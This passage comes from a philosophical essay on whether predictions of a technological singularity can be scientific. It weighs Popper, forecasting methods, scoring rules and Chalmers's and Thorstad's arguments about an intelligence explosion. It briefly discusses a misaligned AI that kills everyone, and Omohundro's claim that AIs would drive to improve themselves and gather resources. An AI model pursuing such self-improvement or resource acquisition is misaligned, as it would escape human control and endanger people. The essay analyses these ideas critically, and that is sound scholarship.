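where k is a positive constant and r measures how strongly present capability helps to produce more. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is ½, capability eventually grows only as the square of the time that has passed. If r is 2, the formula gives an infinite value after a finite time. Existing tools help to build new ones in all three cases. To turn the trend into a law, Kurzweil would need to show why r should be 1, and why it should stay there as the remaining problems change.

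Perone (2017), *The same old historicism, now on AI*, makes the same complaint about futurists who present predictions of a singularity as science on the strength of exponential laws. He says he is not criticising the predictions themselves, which he considers relevant to our future. He also quotes Popper's remark that it is flattering to have the unusual power of predicting history, and that prophets run little risk of exposure because the line between modest prediction and augury is so fluid.

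This is fair criticism of the word "law". But Perone concludes that the predictions are not "scientific by any means", and that conclusion also covers people who never claimed to have a law. Someone can extend a trend by ten years, say what it depends on, and admit that it may stop. Demographers do this when they project a country's population.

### Eclipses and revolutions

In a 1948 address, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", Popper considered an intuitively appealing argument for historicism. The argument is that since astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead, social scientists should be able to predict revolutions. By this reasoning, someone in 1780 who knew half as much about society as the Babylonians knew about the sky should have foreseen the French Revolution.

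Popper replied that scientific predictions are ordinarily conditional. A physicist can predict that a boiler will explode under certain conditions, and an economist can predict that a black market will develop if goods are short, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal trade. If scientists know that the conditions hold, they can derive an unconditional prediction. For example, a doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can predict unconditionally that the patient will develop a rash. Popper used the word "prophecy" for unconditional predictions of history, which he thought nobody could derive in this way. He said a prophecy might come true even if it rested only on a dream.

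Popper argued that people can derive long-term predictions from conditional ones only for systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system qualifies because vast regions of empty space protect it from interference and its bodies repeat the same motions. Such systems are rare even in nature, and modern society is not one of them. Popper granted that new religions and new tyrannies arise in somewhat repetitive ways, so a student of history can foresee them to a limited extent. But the most striking developments in history are new, some of them because of scientific discoveries.

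The prediction "there will be a singularity by 2045" can be divided into two premises, as Popper divided the doctor's prediction. The first is that if machines can design better machines, an intelligence explosion and a break in history will follow. The second is that such machines will exist early enough. Doctors learned the connection between scarlet fever and the rash from many patients, and this doctor has examined this patient. But nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and the second premise is itself a prediction about inventions.

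Good's argument fares better because it is conditional, but that alone does not make it scientific. The economist's claim about black markets is credible because people have seen shortages and price controls many times. Good's argument has only indirect support, from what is known about design, computing and intelligence in general.

### Climate and artificial intelligence

Vaden Masrani and Max Daniel disagreed about how much of this applies to AI. Masrani had used Popper's argument against longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the very distant future. Daniel, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum. Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* summarises Daniel's objections and answers them.

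Daniel's main objection was that astronomers and climate scientists already make successful long-term predictions. He thought predicting when dangerous AI will arrive might be harder than predicting the climate in 2100, but not different in kind. In both cases, people can use laws and trends. For example, if computing power keeps getting cheaper at the present rate, they can calculate when a computer as powerful as a human brain will cost a given amount.

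Daniel also argued that Popper's sense of "predict" is not the one that matters for decisions. Social and economic developments are impossible to predict in that sense, but that does not mean people should do nothing about them. Planners also cannot leave out whatever is hard to predict. A good forecast of warming by 2100 is not much use, he said, if a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with human interests) kills everyone in 2050.

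Masrani replied that climate predictions differ in kind from AI predictions because they rest on laws, while AI predictions rest on trends. Climate scientists use the greenhouse effect, for instance, and the relation between temperature and the amount of water vapour that air can hold. These will still hold in 2100, whereas a trend can stop at any time. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

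This contrast is too neat, because scientists cannot predict how warm the Earth will be in 2100 from the laws of physics alone. The temperature also depends on how much fuel people burn. According to Ćirković and Walker, climate models predict a rise of between 2 and 6 degrees Celsius from 1990 levels, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what policies and technologies people will adopt. Scientists have developed five scenarios for how society might change but have not said how likely each one is, so in Popper's terms they are making conditional predictions rather than prophecies.

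In an appendix, Masrani also draws on the statistician Nate Silver to argue that climate scientists lack the information needed to predict the climate eighty or a hundred years ahead, and that many such predictions are close to meaningless. If so, good physical laws have not been enough to make long-term prediction work even in climate science, the example he chose to illustrate it.

But Masrani is right that AI forecasters lack the kind of theory climate scientists have. Physics narrows down the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide, but no comparable theory gives the amount of computing power that would produce a machine that could redesign itself. Researchers have measured regularities, known as scaling laws, that relate the computing power used to train a language model to how well it predicts text. Despite the name, these look more like trends, since nobody has derived them from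 anything as secure as the laws of physics, and predicting text better is not the same as being able to start an intelligence explosion.

Masrani mentions an astronomical prediction that gives Daniel some support on another point. Two moons of Uranus, Desdemona and Cressida, are predicted to collide in about a million years. The collision will happen only once, so people can predict a system's future even if the system doesn't repeat itself. To make such predictions, astronomers need reliable laws and little outside interference. The novelty of a singularity is therefore not enough to make it unpredictable, and the lack of reliable laws is the greater difficulty.

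The two men also disagree about *The Population Bomb*, which wrongly predicted mass famines in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources. Daniel cited them to show that short-term predictions have a terrible record. Masrani says their mistake was to treat trends as laws. This fits *The Population Bomb*, whose critics complained that it assumed endless exponential growth and no technical or social progress. It fits *The Limits to Growth* less well, because the summary Masrani quotes predicted a collapse only if growth trends did not change, and added that people could change them. Daniel's calculation about the price of computing power is also conditional, so Popper's distinction counts in its favour.

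Masrani says he does not reject all predictions, or even all extrapolation. But he calls the prediction "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Popper's argument does not make this prediction nonsensical, because a trend that could stop may also continue. If the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, nobody can rule out AGI within fifty years either.

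Popper's objection to historicism was partly moral. In an interview that Masrani quotes, he recalled that Marxism had trapped him for a time with the argument that socialism was certain to come. Anyone who resisted it would therefore share the blame for the violence that followed, and everyone had a duty to help it along. Masrani sees the same trap in longtermism, because people who are sure that a superintelligence will one day solve every problem may stop caring about disease and poverty now. Anyone who thinks a good singularity is inevitable does face this danger, but the charge fits Daniel poorly, because he worried about an outcome that he thought people could prevent.

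### A world that becomes harder to predict

Popper thought historical prediction had always been impossible, whereas Ćirković and Walker argue that prediction in general will get harder. Social scientists have a worse record of prediction than natural scientists, although Ćirković and Walker regard this as a difference of degree. The parts of the world that intelligent beings affect, or could affect, are less predictable than the rest, and those parts grow as technology advances. So the universe as a whole should become less predictable over time.

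Ćirković and Walker illustrate the limits of prediction with three packs of cards. Someone turns over the first pack one card at a time without ever reshuffling it, so each card comes up again after exactly 52 turns. The second pack is shuffled each time it runs out, and the third after every card. Ćirković and Walker think our universe is moving from the first kind towards the second, and perhaps eventually towards the third. Some predictions are possible even with the third pack, because an observer who cannot name the next card still knows that somebody will shuffle the pack and turn one over.

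Intelligent action often makes things more predictable, so the weak point in Ćirković and Walker's argument is the premise that it makes them less so. Engineers build dams partly to make a river's flow steadier, and the temperature of a heated room is easier to predict than the weather outside. MacIntyre similarly noted that people coordinate their lives through timetables, which make many of their actions predictable. The premise seems strongest when nobody knows the aims of those in control, or when several groups are working against one another. A race to build superintelligence might well meet these conditions.

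They also extend the argument to beings as far above humans in intellect as humans are above apes. Apes can't predict how a world run by humans will develop, and humans would be equally unable to predict how a world run by such beings would develop. This supports the claim that a singularity would be a discontinuity. It also counts against combining that claim with a detailed account of life afterwards, as Kurzweil seems to do when he describes humans merging with machines.

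Although Ćirković and Walker doubt historical prediction, they predict that scientists will try to create intelligences greater than ours in the coming decades or centuries, by genetic engineering, drugs, computers or other means. They do not assume that anyone will succeed, but they point out that anyone who thinks success impossible must believe that every route will fail. If four independent routes each had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The routes are probably not independent, since intelligence might be hard to increase by any method. But the reasoning shows how people can have grounds to expect an invention without knowing which one it will be.

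Popper distinguished prophecies from technological predictions. In his example, saying that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, in a broader sense of the word that covers any event people cannot prevent. Saying how to build a shelter that will withstand the typhoon is a technological prediction, which tells people how to get a result they want. The philosopher Mark Silcox argues in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* that speculation about the singularity falls on the border between the two, because people regard the event both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason.

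This is a better description than calling the whole thing prophecy. Engineers can sensibly ask what a self-improving machine would need, and test some of the answers. Whether anyone will build one, and what would then happen to human society, are different kinds of question. People can also predict without contradiction that they will lose the ability to predict, just as a card player can know that the dealer is about to reshuffle. Silcox thinks that imagining life among superior AIs calls for even more scepticism about our understanding of history than Popper had.

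### Predictions that Popper allowed

Admirers have sometimes claimed more for Popper's argument than he did. The publisher of Popper's book quotes the economic journalist Samuel Brittan, who wrote in 2005 that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". But Popper said that he had not refuted every kind of social prediction. He thought people could test economic theories, for example, by predicting that certain developments would occur under certain conditions.

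Peter Turchin's work on history fits this description. He builds mathematical models of how societies change and tests their predictions against historical data. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes a passage in which he distinguishes this kind of prediction from prophecy, which states unconditionally what will happen. A historian could test claims about technology in the same way, by checking whether growth sped up in past societies when more people were free to do research.

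Popper also thought that the social sciences could identify things people cannot do, much as physics rules out building a machine that is 100 per cent efficient. Such rules can limit a singularity prediction without putting a date on it. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing and doubled the amount every year, annual spending would exceed the present output of the world economy, which is less than $120 trillion, within seven years. Anyone whose prediction requires that spending to double for ten years has to explain how it would be funded.

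Popper's case is strong against anyone who says that a singularity must come because history is heading that way, or who extends a curve to 2045 and calls it a law. It is much weaker against someone who gives a 20% chance of a singularity by 2045 and claims no law. Masrani expects longtermists to offer roughly this defense, saying that they deal in expected values, which weigh each outcome by its probability. He regards expected values as a device for confusing outsiders. Putting a number on a guess does not make it better founded, but a person who says 20% also accepts an 80% chance that it will not happen by then, whereas Popper's historicists treated the future they predicted as certain.

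## The view that a singularity prediction is a forecast and should be judged as one

Someone who gives a 20% chance of a singularity by 2045 is making a forecast, as a doctor does when she estimates a patient's chance of living another five years. People judge the doctor's estimate by asking how she reached it and how her earlier estimates turned out, without expecting her to know a law that all such patients obey. Some think singularity predictions should be judged the same way.

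People test a hypothesis across many cases, but to assess a forecast they ask how well reasons and evidence support one expected outcome.

| | Testing a hypothesis | Assessing a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A general claim, such as "smoking causes lung cancer" | One course of events, such as whether a certain smoker will have lung cancer by the age of 70 |
| Repeatability | Researchers can examine more smokers | This smoker reaches 70 only once, though the doctor can make forecasts about other patients |
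| Role of evidence | It agrees or conflicts with what the claim implies | It raises or lowers the chance of the outcome |
| Success | The claim survives tests that could have refuted it | The evidence supported the probability at the time, and the forecaster's probabilities match events in the long run |

A singularity forecast depends on hypotheses, just as the doctor's forecast depends on the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer. Someone who gives a 30% chance of a singularity by 2045 probably believes, for instance, that more computing power makes machines better at design. If that belief is false, the forecast loses much of its support, even if a singularity happens for some other reason.

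### Prediction without exact laws

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers accepted the "covering-law" model of science, in which explaining an event means deriving it from laws and circumstances, and predicting it means doing so beforehand. The model fits eclipses well but not a singularity, because nobody knows the laws needed to derive one.

The mathematician Olaf Helmer-Hirschberg and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher rejected this model for most sciences outside physics. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1960), a RAND Corporation report first published as an article in 1959, they counted engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact, and argued that explanation and prediction have different logical structures in these fields. An explanation has to make it credible that the event would happen, whereas a prediction only has to make one outcome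 more credible than its rivals. If three parties have chances of 45%, 30% and 25% of winning an election, the best prediction is that the first party will win, although it will probably lose.

They also defended "quasi-laws", which are law-like generalisations with exceptions. For example, prices usually rise when demand does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, such generalisations help people explain and predict events even though they are not universal. Philosophers disagree about whether to call them laws. Lange (2013) says in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* that they can be laws of an inexact science, and that the qualification "other things being equal" is not hopelessly vague.

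If any exception were acceptable, nothing could count against a quasi-law. Helmer and Rescher therefore required an adequate explanation of each exception that identifies a condition the case failed to meet. For example, price controls would explain why a price did not rise when demand did. Kurzweil could call accelerating returns a quasi-law on these terms, which would be a more modest claim than the one he makes, but he would still have to say which conditions it depends on.

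Helmer and Rescher also gave expert judgement a formal place in prediction. An experienced engineer knows many things that she has never written down and could not easily turn into premises, so her opinion can itself be evidence if her record is good. Helmer helped to develop the Delphi technique at RAND for collecting such opinions. As Rowe and Wright (2001) describe it in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, panel members give anonymous estimates over several rounds, with controlled exchange of information between rounds, and the organisers average the final estimates. Rowe and Wright say that forecasters often need expert opinion because they lack suitable data for statistical methods. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous member to dominate the panel, but averaging cannot remove an error that all the members share.

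*Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies* concludes more generally that arguments for predictions are evidential, meaning that they support a conclusion without proving it. This seems the right way to treat a singularity prediction, but it helps the predictor little, because evidence can support a conclusion very weakly.

### Why the past leaves better evidence than the future

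Scientists also investigate single events that nobody can repeat. The philosopher Carol Cleland argued in papers published in 2001 and 2002 that historical sciences such as geology and palaeontology test their claims differently from laboratory sciences, but just as well. Historical scientists propose several explanations of a past event and then search for a "smoking gun", a trace that fits one explanation much better than the others.

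Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction contained far more iridium than usual. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and much more common in meteorites, so they proposed that an asteroid had hit the Earth. Volcanoes might also have brought up iridium from deep underground, but geologists could test the impact claim without observing a second extinction. They found quartz grains with a pattern of damage that impacts produce and volcanoes are not known to produce, and they later identified a huge buried crater in Mexico.

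Drawing on the philosopher David Lewis, Cleland explains this success by an asymmetry in time. An event usually leaves many separate traces, but a small change beforehand can prevent it. When a ball breaks a window, it scatters hundreds of pieces of glass, and an observer needs only a few of them to tell that the window broke. Somebody who saw the ball coming could not be nearly as sure that the window would break, because a passer-by might have caught the ball.

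The comparison helps singularity forecasters by showing that a claim about a single event can be scientific. But an event in 2045 has left no traces in 2026. People can examine only its possible causes, such as investment in AI or machines that help design other machines, and something may interrupt any of them.

The past is not always easier to know than the future. Many traces of the past have disappeared, so palaeontologists may never know the colour of most dinosaurs. Astronomers can predict an eclipse better than historians can reconstruct many battles. But a singularity is harder to predict than an eclipse because it depends on the people racing to build intelligent machines, who can change their minds.

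Communications of the ACM's *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future* similarly argues that forecasters can trust a computer model whose past results matched what happened, as long as its assumptions continue to hold. As Popper also argued, prediction works best for things that recur, such as the motions of planets, and less well for societies, where so much depends on what people declare they will do. The article therefore concludes that "I don't know" is often the most useful answer. That answer is honest, but it does not distinguish someone who gives a singularity by 2045 a one-in-a-thousand chance from someone who gives it an even chance.

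### Scientific forecasts and forecasts by scientists

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, argued in 2007 that a forecast is scientific when the forecaster uses methods that research has shown to work, not simply because the forecaster is a scientist. Armstrong had collected 140 principles of this kind, including advice to keep methods simple and to compare a forecast with reasonable alternatives.

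They applied the principles to a chapter on climate models in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They found enough information to judge the chapter on 89 of the 140 principles and decided that it violated 72 of those 89. They concluded that there were no scientific forecasts of global warming that they could find, and that claims of future warming had no more credence than claims of future cooling.

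Climate scientists strongly disagreed. Writers at the blog *RealClimate* replied that the panel's projections had already done better than the "no change" forecast that Green and Armstrong preferred. They seem to have been right, because the ten years from 2015 to 2024 were the ten warmest on record. Green and Armstrong's principles came largely from research on business and social forecasting, where simple methods often do well because nobody has a good theory of the causes. Climate scientists have the physics of greenhouse gases, and a sound forecast can fail a checklist that gives little weight to that physics.

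The distinction between scientific forecasts and forecasts by scientists still holds despite the mistake about climate. Shala (2018), in *Foresight and Social Epistemology*, makes a similar point about professional foresight. Research institutions lend their authority to studies of the future, but their reputation does not show that the methods are valid. When a celebrated inventor or the head of an AI company predicts a singularity, people should likewise ask about the method. Singularity forecasters cannot easily use the climate scientists' defence, since they have no comparable theory.

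### How to judge a prediction about AI

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, offer a way to assess AI forecasts in particular. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the Armstrong of the climate audit.) They count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, so they treat falsifiability as a requirement for forecasts rather than a rival standard.

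They sort predictions by the kind of claim each one makes. A timeline, such as "a singularity by 2045", gives a date for a milestone. A scenario, such as Good's intelligence explosion, describes what would follow if certain conditions held. A plan claims that a particular course of action would succeed, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it. Everything else goes under "issues and metastatements", which include claims that a certain obstacle will stop AI and claims about how AIs in general will behave.

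Armstrong and colleagues also sort predictions by method, which largely determines what a critic should examine. A causal model derives the outcome from its supposed causes, so a critic can check each assumption. A non-causal model extends a pattern without explaining it. The "outside view" groups a case with others thought to be similar and predicts a similar outcome, so a critic should ask why those cases belong together. Other predictions rest on philosophical arguments or on judgement, expert or otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues allow experts some room to fill gaps in an argument with their experience, but they think a non-expert's argument has to be sound without that help. They suggest imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber had written it, to avoid being swayed by the predictor's fame.

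Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns combines several of these methods. It groups biological evolution, technology and computing together and is meant to explain the pace of all three. Armstrong and colleagues test it by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. The ancient Greeks might have begun a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death might have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. If such things were possible, the pace of technology depended on accidents rather than on a general law. They conclude that the law is better regarded as a literary device than as a scientific theory.

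If Kurzweil answered that the law fixes only the general shape of progress and leaves the dates to chance, the law would not support a date such as 2045. The test also depends on opinions about what might have happened, which nobody can check. Armstrong and colleagues present the test mainly as a way to find out where people disagree.

Kurzweil's claim does much better on the same test when it is restricted to computing. Armstrong and colleagues find it hard to imagine a technological civilisation in the last fifty years in which computers did not improve exponentially, unless perhaps it had no free market. They add that nobody agrees on why the trend has lasted, which makes it hard to think of anything that would have broken it. This seems a doubtful advantage, because not knowing why a trend has lasted also makes it hard to predict when it will end. By 2012, Communications of the ACM was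 reporting that Moore's law had begun to break down as transistors approached the size of a few atoms.

Kurzweil's record gives some independent evidence about his judgement. Armstrong and colleagues split his 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them, allowing until 2011 for each to come true. The volunteers chose "true" or "weakly true" in 228 of their 531 assessments, or about 43%. Armstrong and colleagues think this is impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. But in assessments that Kurzweil commissioned, he was credited with 102 out of 108 predictions, or 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues infer that he makes poor use of feedback, and they would trust his model of computing trends more than his personal judgement.

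Critics sometimes have to work out what a prediction rules out. Bruce Edmonds argued from a mathematical result that no intelligence can outperform every other in all circumstances. This doesn't exclude superintelligence, because a machine could still outperform every human in every situation that a human will ever meet. The argument is therefore almost no evidence about whether a singularity will happen.

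Other predictions combine a claim that something could happen with a stronger claim that it probably will. Steve Omohundro argued that an AI built for almost any goal, even winning at chess, would be driven to improve itself and gather resources. Armstrong and colleagues think he made a strong case that this could happen. To show that it is very likely, he would need further assumptions, since many intelligent humans make no effort to become more rational or powerful. Similarly, a believer in the intelligence explosion must show that machines able to redesign themselves will do so.

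Even careful use of these methods can mislead. In 1955, four leading scientists proposed a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College, in which ten men would work on language, abstraction and self-improvement in machines. They expected significant progress on at least one of these problems. They had relevant experience and had divided the work sensibly, but the problems proved far harder than they thought. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no training in computing, mocked the field and correctly predicted that its optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues admit that any reasonable assessment at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group more than Dreyfus. These cases show that a forecast can come from good people with a sensible plan and still be badly wrong. Since famous cases are often famous because they surprised people, these two are not enough to show that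 assessment is useless.

Experts generally judge best when they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn how they did. AI forecasters seldom have either advantage, and Armstrong and colleagues found that published dates for human-level AI look little better than guesses. They recommend dividing a forecast into parts and using an explicit model where possible, so that other people can examine it.

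### Scoring a probability

If a weather forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain and the day stays dry, she has made a poor forecast for that day. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how poor. In its simplest form it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability she gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a forecast of 0.2 scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The outcome refutes neither forecast.

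The score rewards honesty. Suppose she thinks the real chance of rain is q but announces p. She should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. With a belief of 70%, she can expect 0.21 if she says so and 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%.

Over many forecasts, people can also check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities she states match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated and makes 100 independent forecasts of 70%, about 70 of the events should happen. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, so anything from 61 to 79 would be unremarkable. If only 50 happened, the total would be more than four standard deviations below 70, which would be strong evidence that her probabilities were wrong.

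Independence matters because a hundred forecasts about AI in 2030 might all depend on whether companies keep spending heavily on computers. If the spending stopped, most of them could fail together, and a forecaster's one mistake would look like dozens.

Calibration is also not enough by itself. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who always says 30% is perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. Her average Brier score is 0.21. A better forecaster might say 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and be just as well calibrated. It would still rain on 30% of days, but her average score would be lower, and so better, at 0.09.

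Scores are most useful for comparing forecasters who answered the same questions, because some questions are much harder than others. Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011) makes this point about *The Economist*, whose annual forecasts might look bad in one year and good in another. Readers can learn little from a single year's results and more from a tournament between methods. Meteorologists can hold such a tournament every day, but a first singularity can happen at most once.

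### The objection that one event gives no series

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focused on this difficulty in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They were writing about estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but a singularity is equally unprecedented, so most of their argument applies to it too.

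Narayanan and Kapoor ask where a probability of AI catastrophe could come from. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A poker player can calculate the chance of a flush from a precise model of the cards. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, so their figures are personal judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing these judgements as numbers makes them look better founded than they are. They point out that different groups of forecasters give very different figures.

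One answer to the objection that a singularity would be unique is that every event is unique if described in enough detail. No two drivers are the same, and insurers still group them. This is true, but the choice of group matters far more for a singularity. Comparing it with farming and industry, two great changes in human life in about ten thousand years, gives about a 0.4% chance of another in any twenty years. Comparing it with technologies that engineers were already working on intensively, perhaps half of which succeeded within twenty years, gives a much higher chance. Insurers can find out which grouping of drivers best predicts accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of singularities.

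A more promising reply is to test the forecasters on other questions when the event cannot provide a test. Cooke and Goossens's *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* reviews 45 panels that used this kind of method. Nearly all the panels answered both the questions that nobody could yet answer and questions from their own field for which the organisers could obtain the true answers. Experts usually give a range for each quantity, with a 5% chance that the true value lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above. On twenty questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect about two true values to fall outside her ranges. If eight did, she would almost certainly be overconfident, and the organisers could give her other answers less weight.

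So a judgement can be subjective without being arbitrary. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) argues that people should collect such judgements as carefully and scientifically as they can, since every part of science relies on them. But testing people on questions with known answers works as a check only if their skill carries over to the unknown one. An engineer who accurately estimates how often valves fail probably has useful knowledge about a new valve. It is much less clear that someone good at forecasting elections, or next year's AI benchmarks, knows anything special about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasting skill carries over to such questions.

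They also argue that ordinary scoring can hardly detect errors about very rare events. If a catastrophe does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.00000001, a negligible difference even though the first forecast was a hundred times higher. This is a serious problem for estimates of extinction risk, but a smaller one for a forecast that puts the chance of a singularity by 2045 at 40%.

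With larger probabilities, even a single outcome can be informative. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 20%, and people trust the two equally beforehand. If the event happens, the odds that the first had the better model rise to 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1. This is still much weaker evidence than a long record would provide, and for a singularity it would arrive too late to help anyone prepare.

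Defenders of numerical forecasts often say that people have to act on some probability, whether or not they state it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a person's probabilities show in the bets she is willing to make. A government that spends nothing on preparing for superintelligence is in effect betting that it will not come soon. This explains why people may want a number, but it does not give them a good one, since someone who puts the probability of superintelligence soon at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both bet consistently.

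Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to people who reasonably disagree, and that an unsupported probability estimate cannot do this. That standard is stricter than the one people apply to their private beliefs. A researcher may reasonably choose a career because she thinks there is a 20% chance of a singularity, even if her evidence would not justify a government in banning a technology.

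In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that probabilities of AI risk lack a sound basis. They recommend policies that make society more resilient and would be useful under many different assumptions about AI. Such policies reduce the need for an exact probability, though a government still has to decide how much to spend on them. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They support this with the slow spread of earlier technologies such as electricity, which is an outside view in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues. Their prediction is also a forecast, even without a percentage, and someone who expects a faster singularity can fairly ask why AI belongs in the same group as electricity.

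## The view that singularity predictions can be turned into testable hypotheses

People can test some of the hypotheses behind a singularity forecast long before the date it gives. Eden and three other editors based a book of essays, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), on this view. They thought the many speculative forecasts of a singularity had cast doubt on the subject's scientific rigour, and they wanted to recast the idea as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture".

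The plural in the title is sensible because the book deals with several conjectures, and evidence against one may not count against the others. These conjectures include the intelligence explosion and whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a brain as software. Modis's S-curve appeared in this book, so he was doing roughly what the editors wanted when he compared two competing curves.

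### The premises of Chalmers's argument

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers split the intelligence explosion into separate claims. He calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades.

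| Step | Kind of claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| There will be AI before long | A prediction with a limit of centuries | Progress in AI and in simulating brains |
| If there is AI, there will soon be AI+ | Empirical and conditional | Whether people can keep improving the method that produced the AI |
| If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ | Empirical and conditional | Whether better designers build proportionately better designers |
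| Absent defeaters, a system that can build a better one will do so | True by definition | None |

By "defeaters", Chalmers means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. He doesn't include everything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial. But he admits that a shortage of resources could be classified either way. If progress stopped for lack of computer chips, one person could call the shortage a defeater and keep the argument, while another could say that the machines never had the capacity to build better ones, which would make a premise false.

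The third step needs the most empirical support. It assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The machines then never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first, however many generations follow. Both series begin with a 10% gain, so nobody could tell them apart from the first gain alone.

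Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system that people can build. This makes the argument more plausible but harder to test, because "some type of system can keep improving itself" is an existential statement. If language models stopped improving, a defender could say that a different kind of AI would do better. Researchers can refute the thesis only for a kind of system that its defenders have named.

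### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this so implausible at the outset that only very strong evidence could make it credible, but someone who finds Good's reasoning natural will start from different odds. Thorstad's other objections are more useful here because they rest on facts about research and computing.

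The most important of them is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields slowed. Even Moore's law fits the pattern, because the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. A better fisherman still faces the same pond, so Thorstad expects AI researchers to run into the same difficulty.

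He seems right about the pond. But chips kept improving at a fairly steady rate during those decades because companies hired more researchers and spent more money. In an intelligence explosion, the AIs would supply the extra effort themselves, and the outcome would depend on whether that effort grew faster than the problems got harder. Evidence from drugs and farming helps us estimate how fast problems get harder, but very little of it bears on how fast the AIs' effort would grow.

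Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of the work in a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. A tenfold speedup in AI research would still be extraordinary, though. He adds that physics sets limits too, as it has for Moore's law.

His last objection is that exponential increases in the computing power applied to chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil have produced only linear improvements in performance. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion.

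However, whether performance grew linearly depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Chalmers conceded that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. To avoid this problem, people need to measure something that matters in its own right, such as how much faster research goes when better AIs help with it.

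Thorstad is most convincing when he examines the evidence believers have offered. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by pointing out that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that large returns will continue.

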